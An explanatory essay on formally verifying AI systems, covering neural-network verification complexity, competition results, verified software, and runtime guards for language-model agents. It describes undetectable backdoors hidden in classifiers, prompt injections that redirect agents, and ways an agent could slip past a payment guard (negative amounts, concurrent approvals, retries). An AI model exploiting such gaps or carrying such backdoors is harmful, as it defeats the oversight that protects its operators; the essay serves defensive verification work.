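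Scrivens's simplest verifier starts from a version of the system known to be safe by some margin *m*. If changing the parameters by a distance *d* can change the system's behavior by at most *Ld*, then every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe, and the verifier can accept it. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a verifier of this kind accepted 35.2 percent of safe changes to a set of 147,456 parameters. It was guaranteed to reject unsafe changes only if the true value of *L* was no higher than the estimate it used. Scrivens had a guarantee without this condition only for sets of up to 17,408 parameters. The method also permits only small changes from a version with a known margin, so moving further would require a new proof of the system's margin. Still, this kind of verifier doesn't need a supervisor as general as the system it checks.

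The arguments differ mainly in what they generalize over:

| Argument | What it quantifies over | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues on containment | Every program and input | No algorithm blocks all harmful runs and allows all harmless ones | Strategies that also block some harmless runs, and proofs about particular systems |
| Melo and colleagues on halting | Every AI system, then every system with fixed-size inputs that always halts | No general test of alignment exists, but exhaustive checking is possible in the restricted case | How to write the judge, afford the check and combine parts safely |
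| Agarwal on hardness | Every neural network in a broad class | If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on all of them | Fast, sound verification of networks chosen to make it possible |
| Agarwal on finite queries | Every system that fits a finite set of observed outputs | Black-box tests alone can't certify untested behavior without further assumptions | Proofs that use the code or weights |
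| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Every formal statement and every finite structure | No algorithm decides which statements are true in all finite structures | Checking one finite machine, and individual proofs that cover all sizes |
| Self-modification | Every program that a harmful update rule might change | No algorithm always determines whether an update changes a program's safety status | Update rules that provably preserve a property |
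| Regress of supervisors | Supervisors as general as the systems they check | Adding more such supervisors doesn't remove the undecidability | A fixed proof checker that rejects every unproven change |

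## How hard is it to verify a finite system?

A deployed language model accepts inputs only up to a maximum length, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Verifying such a system is feasible only if the verifier can settle the question without trying every input.

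### Two neurons by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0. Here is a network with two of them, where the input *x* can be any number from 0 to 1:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron in turn:

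- *x* lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(*x*) does too.
- *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- *y* is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines two values that no single input produces. The first neuron reaches its largest value only at *x* = 1, while the second neuron takes its smallest value only when *x* is 0.5 or less.

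We can prove the claim by splitting the inputs at 0.5, because the network is linear on each side:

- If *x* is at most 0.5, the second neuron is 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5.
- If *x* is at least 0.5, then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5.

So *y* never exceeds 0.5. In the second case, the verifier has to keep the formula and cancel the two *x*'s. If it went back to ranges, it would again get a bound of 1.

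Each neuron that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so *n* neurons can require up to 2^*n* cases. Ten neurons give at most 1,024 cases, but 300 neurons could give about 2 × 10^90.

Better bounds can make much of the splitting unnecessary. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least α*z*. In our network this gives

*y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 0.5),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1 − α/2. With α = 0 we get the old bound of 1. With α = 1 we get 0.5, which proves the claim without any splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically and splits cases when the bounds are still too loose. If a bound proves the claim for one branch, the tool can skip every case within that branch.

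This can save a great deal of work. One of the competition's benchmarks uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools solved all 186 problems in this benchmark within the time limit of about two minutes per problem.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written, not just on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can switch between zero and positive, which makes the same claim harder to prove. A company that wants a proof should therefore consider how easy a network is to verify when choosing one.

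### From NP to EXPSPACE

The first half of Agarwal's trilemma rests on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether some input makes the network violate its specification, and a program can check a proposed input by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

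The proof turns logical formulas into networks. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

is 1 when "*a* or *b*" is true and 0 when it is false. More neurons can combine many such clauses and exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The finished network can output 1 only if some choice of values makes the whole formula true. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The competition includes 100 networks of this kind, encoding formulas with up to 100 variables, and at least two tools solved every one. So a class of problems can be NP-complete even though many of its members are manageable.

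Other verification problems belong to larger classes:

| Class | What it contains | A complete problem, meaning one of the hardest in the class |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check | Can any input make this ReLU network break a given linear rule? |
| PSPACE | Problems that need only polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time | Does this finite system satisfy a temporal-logic specification? |
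| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but the evidence may be exponentially long | Does this transformer accept any input up to a length limit written in digits? |
| EXPSPACE | Problems that need at most exponential memory | Does this unique-hard-attention transformer accept any input, however long? |

Each class contains the ones above it. It has been proved that no fast general method exists for the problems in the last two rows. The same is believed of the first two, but that belief rests on unproved conjectures.

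Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, an attention mechanism gathers information from other positions, normally as a weighted average. Theorists often study a simpler version, unique-hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring one. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. Determining whether two of them accept the same inputs is equally hard.

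The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check the record of a gigantic computation. Roughly, the input is a series of snapshots of a computer's memory, in which every cell has a number. For each cell, the attention mechanism finds the most recent earlier cell with the same number, and the transformer checks that the change follows the computer's rules. If the cell numbers have *N* binary digits, each snapshot has 2^*N* cells. A counter that fills this memory goes through 2^(2^*N*) values before it stops. For *N* = 10, the shortest input the transformer accepts is more than 10^308 symbols long.

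No deployed model could read such an input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem with a limit on input length. For a broad class of transformers that read a whole input and accept or reject it, the problem is NP-complete if the verifier's time is measured against the limit. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the time is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit, which is only seven for a limit of a million. A context window rules out astronomically long inputs but still leaves exponentially many shorter ones.

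The difficulty also depends on the details of the architecture. Bergsträßer and colleagues' construction needs attention to pick the most recent of several equally good matches. They show that the problem drops to NEXPTIME if attention looks only at earlier positions and always picks the first match. NEXPTIME is still a very large class, but designers can make verification easier by giving up some of what a model can express.

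*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites several of these results as evidence that alignment is not solvable in general. But it also points out that they describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Behavior over many steps

A payment program runs for months, so some of its requirements are about the order of events. Linear temporal logic is a language for writing requirements like "the program never pays an invoice before a manager approves it" and "the program eventually pays every approved invoice". As Großmann notes, Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that checking a finite system against a specification in this logic is PSPACE-complete.

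Even a simple specification can take a lot of computation to check, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the system tracks. If the program records whether each of 30 suppliers is approved, that alone gives more than a billion combinations.

Bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced in 1999, limits the search to the first *k* steps. The verifier writes one long formula about the states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ:

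Start(*s*₀) and Step(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and Step(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and (Bad(*s*₀) or … or Bad(*s*ₖ)).

A solver then looks for states that make the formula true. If it finds some, they form a complete record of how the system goes wrong. If it proves there are none, the system cannot go wrong within *k* steps.

That proof does not cover step *k* + 1. Suppose the company adds a rule that total spending must not exceed $10,000, and the program makes one payment of up to $500 at each step without checking the total. A bounded check for 20 steps finds no violation because 20 payments come to at most $10,000, but the twenty-first payment can push the total over the limit.

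To cover every later step, the verifier needs an argument by induction. Suppose the company changes the program so that it refuses any payment that would take the total above $10,000. The verifier then proves two things:

1. The total is within the limit at the start.
2. If the total is within the limit before a step, it is within the limit after it.

Together the two proofs cover any number of steps, although the verifier has examined only one. Sometimes the second proof fails because of a state that satisfies the rule but that the system can never reach. The verifier can then look for a stronger rule that excludes this state, or assume that the previous *k* steps were all acceptable instead of just one. If it can show that the system can get to every reachable state within *d* steps, checking *d* steps is enough, but *d* may be nearly as large as the number of states.

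The same distinction applies when a neural network controls a machine. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a given period. The cersyve benchmark uses an inductive guarantee instead. One network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the system never leaves the set. Three tools settled all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The networks had only a few thousand parameters, and the systems they controlled had two to six state variables. The guarantees also depend on the designers' model of how each system moves.

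### Does it matter that safe systems are rare?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that the difficulty of verification is one of five barriers that together make it impossible to guarantee safe, highly capable AI through machine learning. Yao claims that society will demand lower error rates as systems become more capable, while the work needed to verify them grows exponentially. Two of the barriers are about how hard it is to find or check a safe system, and their proofs have serious gaps.

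Yao's theorem about checking is sound in its basic form. Given a logical formula with *m* variables, one can build a system that takes values for those variables as input and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* combinations of values. Deciding whether it is perfectly safe is complete for coNP, the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have evidence that is quick to check.

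Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, and claims that verifying a tolerance of one failure in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−*m*, which shrinks as the system grows. One in a billion is below that limit only when *m* is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger systems the proof doesn't apply, and an auditor could instead test three billion random inputs. If the true failure rate were one in a billion, she would find a failure with 95 percent probability. This test is tractable, though it wouldn't prove the system safe, and she would learn little from it if real inputs differ from her random ones.

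Another of Yao's theorems is that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have zero volume, so a setting picked at random has zero probability of being safe. Yao argues that some small change to a safe network always reduces its safety margin, so there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. This argument fails for a network with a safety margin above zero, because the margin changes continuously with the parameters, as Yao notes in the proof, and a small enough change can't reduce it to zero.

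The two-neuron network is a counterexample. It has seven weights and biases, counting those that are zero. Changing each of them by up to 0.01 moves the output by less than 0.07. The original output never exceeds 0.5, so the changed output stays below 0.6. The safe settings therefore include a small seven-dimensional box, which has positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372 percent of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below 1 percent. This standard is looser than perfect safety, but about one policy in 270 met it, so the set of policies that meet it is not infinitely thin.

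Yao also counts the possible policies. A policy assigns a yes or no to every combination of *m* bits, so there are 2^(2^*m*) of them. If only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536 for four bits and about 1 in 10^308 for ten.

Most specifications allow more than one safe policy, but safe policies can still be extremely rare. Suppose a program reads a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023 and either pays or refuses. To never pay more than $500, it must refuse the 523 larger amounts, and it can either pay or refuse the other 501. Only about one policy in 10^157 meets this requirement. Yet adding a first line that refuses amounts above $500 makes any unsafe program safe.

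Rarity is an obstacle for someone who chooses programs at random. Correct list-sorting programs are also a tiny fraction of all programs, yet programmers write them every day.

A trained network is a harder case because nobody writes its behavior line by line. Yao argues that a typical training path will almost certainly miss a sufficiently thin set of safe policies, but training doesn't select policies at random, and it can approach even a single point. For example, when a straight line is fitted to data, exactly one pair of slope and intercept gives the smallest squared error. A standard training method approaches that pair from any starting point because each step reduces the error. Whether training leads toward safe behavior depends on what it rewards and which examples it uses, and we can't learn either by counting policies.

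Yao has a stronger point about examples. If a kind of disaster happens once in a million cases, a developer needs about a million independent cases to expect to see it once. Yao also argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, so they can't list the safety rules either. This doesn't follow for every rule. A company that needs machine learning to read handwritten invoices can still state its payment limit. The argument is much more convincing for a rule such as "avoid harm".

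### What tools have verified

The competition is a good guide to how well verifiers work on networks that people have trained. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. A tool solved a problem by proving the claim or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The third-placed tool solved 79 percent, and the median tool solved 53 percent.

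These figures depend heavily on the mix of problems. Nearly a third came from a single benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91 percent of the rest. Ladner and colleagues report results for these benchmarks, among others:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Claim | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys rules for given situations | 186 of 186 |
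| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Rephrased sentences stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the image generators are much larger than the classifiers, but only five of their input numbers vary, each within a small range. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes cases that a basic method could prove, so the solve rate would be higher for typical images.

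The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The claims to be verified about it allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image. The benchmark designed around transformers uses image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Language models are far larger, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider practical verification of transformers still largely out of reach.

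Most of these claims are also weaker than what people usually mean by safety. A proof that tiny changes won't alter the label of one photograph doesn't apply to the next photograph. The sentence benchmark uses rephrased versions of questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and a language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gives the right class for every point in a box around these lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new way of asking the question could fall outside the box. Even within the boxes, the claim was false in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

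Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In a benchmark built from such networks, one classifier labeled 84 percent of images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66 percent that small changes to the image wouldn't alter the correct label. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labeled 57 percent correctly, and the verifier could certify 35 percent. Across six networks of this kind, a verifier with 1,000 seconds for each image ran out of time on 5 percent of the images. Requiring a proof already means a substantial loss of accuracy in image recognition, whereas a payment program loses little.

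Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. One of them did so 955 times because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a wrong certification is harder to catch. If every tool wrongly certified the same network, the organizers might never notice. So they include some problems whose answers they already know, and they hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

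Rounding also makes verification harder. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, and two computers may round slightly differently. When an output lies very close to the limit, a network can satisfy the specification in exact arithmetic but violate it when run on a computer.

Another approach is to work out how a network performs its task and use this to shorten the proof. In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a proof by exhaustion has to run the model on nearly 17 million inputs. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and found that more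 accurate explanations of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. But shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, because the small errors that an explanation left out added up. These results are encouraging for using interpretability to construct proofs, but language models perform much more complex tasks than finding the largest of four numbers.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

The competition's networks come from people who want verifiers to succeed, or at least to have a fair test, but a dishonest supplier may want them to fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. That person can then use a secret key to change the classifier's answer by very slightly altering almost any input. The classifier looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the key.

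Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor with black-box access can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and an honest one differ, and for certain kinds of network and training method, even an efficient auditor with white-box access can't tell them apart.

This also limits sound verifiers. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier tries to certify that small changes to an input never alter a classifier's answer. It must reject the backdoored classifier. If it certified a noticeable share of honest classifiers of the same kind, an auditor could use its verdicts to tell the two apart, which is impossible under the assumptions. So it must also reject nearly all the honest ones.

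The result applies only to particular kinds of network, and a company can refuse to buy those. If a sound verifier proves that no small change to a given image alters the label, then no backdoor based on small changes works on that image, whoever trained the network. The company can also train the network itself, using its own random numbers. But it can't safely accept a network from an untrusted supplier just because a careful inspection found no backdoor.

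### Verified software and its cost

Engineers have proved much stronger claims about conventional software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In 2009 Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The proof rules out whole categories of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

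The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of new tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. That comes to about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The other assumptions still matter. Even if the proof is correct, the system can misbehave because a memory chip is faulty or because the specification permits something it shouldn't.

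CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. By 2009 this work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers on huge numbers of random programs. They reported more than 300 bugs in total, but the errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Even a correct compiler, though, preserves mistakes in the source program, such as a payment limit of $5,000 that should have been $500.

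AI has begun to reduce the labor involved. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27 percent in Lean, where they had to supply more of the steps. On a related test, adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of these tasks were far smaller than an operating system kernel, so the results don't show that verifying a new kernel like seL4 would now take little labor.

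AI also makes verifiers easier to build. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote Vibecheck in two months, under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and beat tools that specialists had developed for years. It had no recorded wrong answers, though that doesn't prove it is sound.

If AI can write the program, the proof and even the verifier, more of the remaining human work is on the specification and the assumptions.

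## Can we verify an agent's permitted actions instead of the agent?

A company that can't verify a network with billions of parameters can still verify a short program that controls the network's access to the company's bank account. This program, called a runtime guard, checks each proposed action against a rule before it takes effect. The agent can propose any payment, but only the guard can send one, so proving that the guard enforces the rule also proves that every payment follows it.

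Suppose the company wants the agent's payments to add up to no more than $500. The guard keeps a running total:

```
total = 0
for each payment the agent proposes
    if amount > 0 and total + amount <= 500
        total = total + amount
        send the payment
    otherwise
        block it
```

The proof that the total never exceeds $500 is by induction, as it was for the $10,000 limit. The total starts at $0. It stays the same if the guard blocks a payment, and if the guard sends one, the guard has just checked that the new total is at most $500.

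The limit therefore holds after any number of proposals. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses them, so it covers a language model, a program that rewrites itself every night, and an agent that has read the guard's code and is trying to empty the account. It also covers a contrapredictive agent, which can do the opposite of what anyone predicts but can still only make proposals.

Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle, because it covers only properties that some programs have and others lack. Every guarded program stays within the limit, so a verifier that always answers "yes" is right about all of them. The earlier `test` program pays $501 if another program, `mystery`, ever stops. With the guard, `test` pays nothing in either case, so we can verify that it stays within the limit without finding out whether `mystery` stops.

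The check that the amount is positive is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could propose a payment of −$1,000, which would lower the total to −1,000, and then pay out $1,500. The induction would still correctly show that `total` never exceeds 500, but `total` would no longer match the money that had left the account.

The induction also assumes that the guard handles one proposal at a time. If two copies of the guard run at once when the total is $300, each may approve a $200 payment, and the company will have spent $700. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) make the same assumption for a guard whose core they verified in Lean. Their guard counts a call against its limit before making it, and keeps it counted even if it fails. Otherwise an agent could retry after an unclear error message and pay twice.

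### Which rules can a guard enforce?

A guard knows what the agent has done so far but not what it will do next. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what this means for guards that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. They can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

- The guard sees a single run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself.
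- The program may stop at any moment, so the guard can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
- The guard has to stop a bad run after finitely many steps.

The rule can still depend on what happened earlier. One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The guard for this rule is a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second, where it blocks any attempt to send. Schneider calls such machines security automata.

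A guard of this kind can't ensure that the program pays every approved invoice, since stopping a program won't make it pay. "No supplier waits more than 30 days" is a safety property, because anyone can see the violation on day 31. But the guard can't enforce this either, because the deadline will pass even if it stops the program. The guard could pay the supplier itself on day 30 if the company gave it that power, but it would then have to judge which invoices are valid, which was the agent's job.

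If a guard enforces a safety property, it still enforces that property when it blocks more actions. A guard that blocks everything therefore enforces every safety property, so a test of a guard has to measure how much useful work still gets done. Schneider also points out that guards combine easily. If one guard checks the total and another checks that the supplier is approved, a payment that passes both satisfies both rules.

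This works only if the company installs the guard so that every payment goes through it and the agent cannot change the guard's code or running total. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including hidden low-level ones. The guard's operating system and compiler must also work correctly, which is one reason to use verified ones.

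### Holding actions back and rewriting programs

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied guards that can suppress a program's actions and insert them later, as well as stop the program. Suppose the company requires a log entry for every payment, and the agent tries to make a payment before logging it. A guard that can only stop the agent has to block the payment, because the agent might never write the entry. A guard that can also suppress and insert actions can tell the agent that the payment went through, wait for the log entry, and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that these guards can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, including many rules about complete transactions.

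This works only if nobody outside has to respond to the suppressed action. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a guard can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. A payment has the same problem if the supplier ships the goods only after the money arrives. The company could instead require the log entry to come before the payment, which turns the rule into a safety property that a simple guard can enforce.

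Another option is to change the program before it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared this with guards and with static checks, which accept or reject a program in advance. A static check can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is decidable. A guard can enforce some undecidable rules, since it only has to wait until a forbidden action is about to happen. A rewriter has to meet two requirements:

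- Every program it produces obeys the rule.
- If a program already obeyed the rule, the rewritten version behaves the same way.

A rewriter can do this without determining whether the original program would have broken the rule. It might insert the running-total check into the program before every payment instruction.

Rewriting can also enforce rules that a guard can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. A guard can't enforce this because it would have to compare two possible runs, and no algorithm can always do that. A rewriter changes the program to leave the file out of any listing of the folder. The same approach helps with the program that had to publish the same report whichever of two secret prices it learned. No method can confirm every program that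 keeps the secret, but the company can replace the price with a blank before the program reads it.

Hamlen and colleagues also found that Schneider's conditions admit some rules that a guard can't enforce. In one example, a service lends programs a resource that it can't take back by force. A program signals that it has finished with the resource, and the service lends it to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, a guard will detect it, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent this, the guard would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether that program would ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

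### Shields and models of the environment

The running total depends only on payments that the guard itself sends, but many rules also depend on events elsewhere. Suppose the account must never be overdrawn, the balance on Monday is $400, and $300 in wages will leave automatically on Tuesday. A $200 payment on Monday doesn't overdraw the account that day, but it will cause an overdraft on Tuesday unless more money comes in first. A guard that checks only for immediate violations would allow the payment.

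Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has the same difficulty, because a learning agent tries actions without knowing where they lead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues addressed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) with a guard called a shield. To build one, the designers need an automaton for the safety rule and a model that lists how the environment might respond to each action. The model doesn't need probabilities. Each state combines a state of the automaton with a state of the environment, and an algorithm works backward from the violations:

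1. Mark every state that breaks the rule, such as a negative balance.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The marking process always finishes if there are finitely many states. The shield then allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, so by induction an agent that starts in an unmarked state never breaks the rule.

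In the example, step 2 marks every balance below $300 on Monday, because such a balance leads to an overdraft even if the agent does nothing. The next round marks balances below $300 on Sunday, since in the model, customers may not pay by Monday. On Monday the shield therefore allows payments of up to $100. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a bad choice with an allowed one, and it can do either while the agent is still learning.

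The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If wages rise to $350 and nobody updates the model, the shield will approve a payment that leaves $300, and the account will be overdrawn on Tuesday, even though the proof about the model is still correct. The shield also gets harder to build as the model grows, because each new detail multiplies the number of states. A company can avoid both problems when a rule about the agent's own actions is enough. Großmann, who denies that general guarantees of alignment are possible, accepts that restricting an agent to approved actions may be a solvable problem.

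### Proof-carrying code

A guard may block an action when a job is half finished, such as paying the caterer after the agent has booked the venue. Static checks find problems before the program starts and don't slow it down afterward. George Necula introduced a version called proof-carrying code in 1997. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's rule, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Schneider explains that people originally had to write these proofs by hand, but a compiler can produce them for some rules.

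Suppose a software firm sells the company a payment program with a proof that it never spends more than $500 in total. The company doesn't have to trust the firm or know how it found the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof is no longer valid for it and the checker rejects it, or the proof is still valid and the altered program also stays within the limit.

The firm can avoid the usual obstacles to verifying a large neural network by putting the running-total guard around the network, selling the two as a single program, and attaching the short induction proof. Schneider and a colleague built tools that insert security automata directly into a program's code in this way, though users then have to trust the tools.

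*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* treats shielding and proof-carrying code as methods that must each give up generality, fast verification or an exact guarantee. The running-total guard gives up very little of these. The agent behind it can be as general as its designers like and can keep rewriting itself, as long as the guard stays the same. Each check takes a fraction of a second, and the limit is exact. The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only the total.

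### Guards for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $80 to this card". This gives designers an obvious place to put a guard. Designers usually also give the agent written rules, but agents often break them. Sometimes the cause is a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email or web page for the agent to read.

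*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard, written in Lean. It allows a call only if at least one permission covers the call, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the guard can check all of this without an error. It refuses the call if data needed for a check is missing. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. When a rule requires the customer's consent, that consent covers one exact action and can be used only once. The agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that the customer agreed, because the guard gets its facts from the company's records.

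Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard's decisions always match a separate definition of the policy in temporal logic. Lean checks this proof once, when someone builds the policy, so it doesn't delay individual calls. Their policies for retail, airline and telecom agents have 45 rules in 583 lines.

Other systems differ mainly in what their rules can refer to. *Soteria* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), rules can depend on where a piece of data came from, traced through a whole chain of events, even when several agents handled it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate written instructions into Cedar,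 an existing language for access rules. On a medical benchmark, the translated rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) also generated rules automatically from written policies. Both they and Sankar and colleagues tested their guards, and the table shows the results. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers, while DTap and AgentDojo also test agents with prompt injections. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran a version of Progent, an earlier system, that generates new rules for each request.

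| Guard | Test | Forbidden calls or successful attacks, without and with the guard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | τ²-bench | At least 33 calls, then 0 | 72.7%, then 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | DTap, direct attacks | 57.9%, then 5.9% | 53.1%, then 12.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | 66.3% of calls that change records, then 2.6% | Preserved or improved |
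| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench, retail | 30.8% of such calls, then 6.9% | Preserved or improved |
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5%, then 0% | 79.2%, then 70.8% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5%, then 5.6% | 79.2%, then 62.5% |

The two sets of τ²-bench results aren't comparable because the agents and the rules were different. Sankar and colleagues found their 33 forbidden calls in only 28 of 1,390 unguarded conversations, whereas Yu and colleagues counted most of the airline agent's changes as violations. Yu and colleagues' rate depends heavily on how one reads a sentence in the airline policy that requires the customer to confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate without a guard drops from 66.3 to 36.8 percent.

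In the DTap test, the guard blocked most useful work, mainly because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, and there the task success rate stayed at about 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

A guard can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that a forbidden change to a database can leave the agent unable to complete the task, so blocking the change keeps the task possible. Yu and colleagues report that the four simple guards in that study raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42 percent. Explaining a refusal also helps. When Sankar and colleagues' guard identified which rule a call had broken, agents went on to meet the requirement and complete 9.1 percent of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5 percent when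 the guard only refused.

These guards take very little time to run. Yu and colleagues' guard decides in microseconds. When they instead had a language model check every call that changed records, the simulations took 74 percent longer.

### Mistakes in the rules

A guard that checks an agent's actions enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) says that its system enforces policies perfectly, but that its biggest limitation is writing the policy, because nothing in the system can ensure that a policy is complete or correct.

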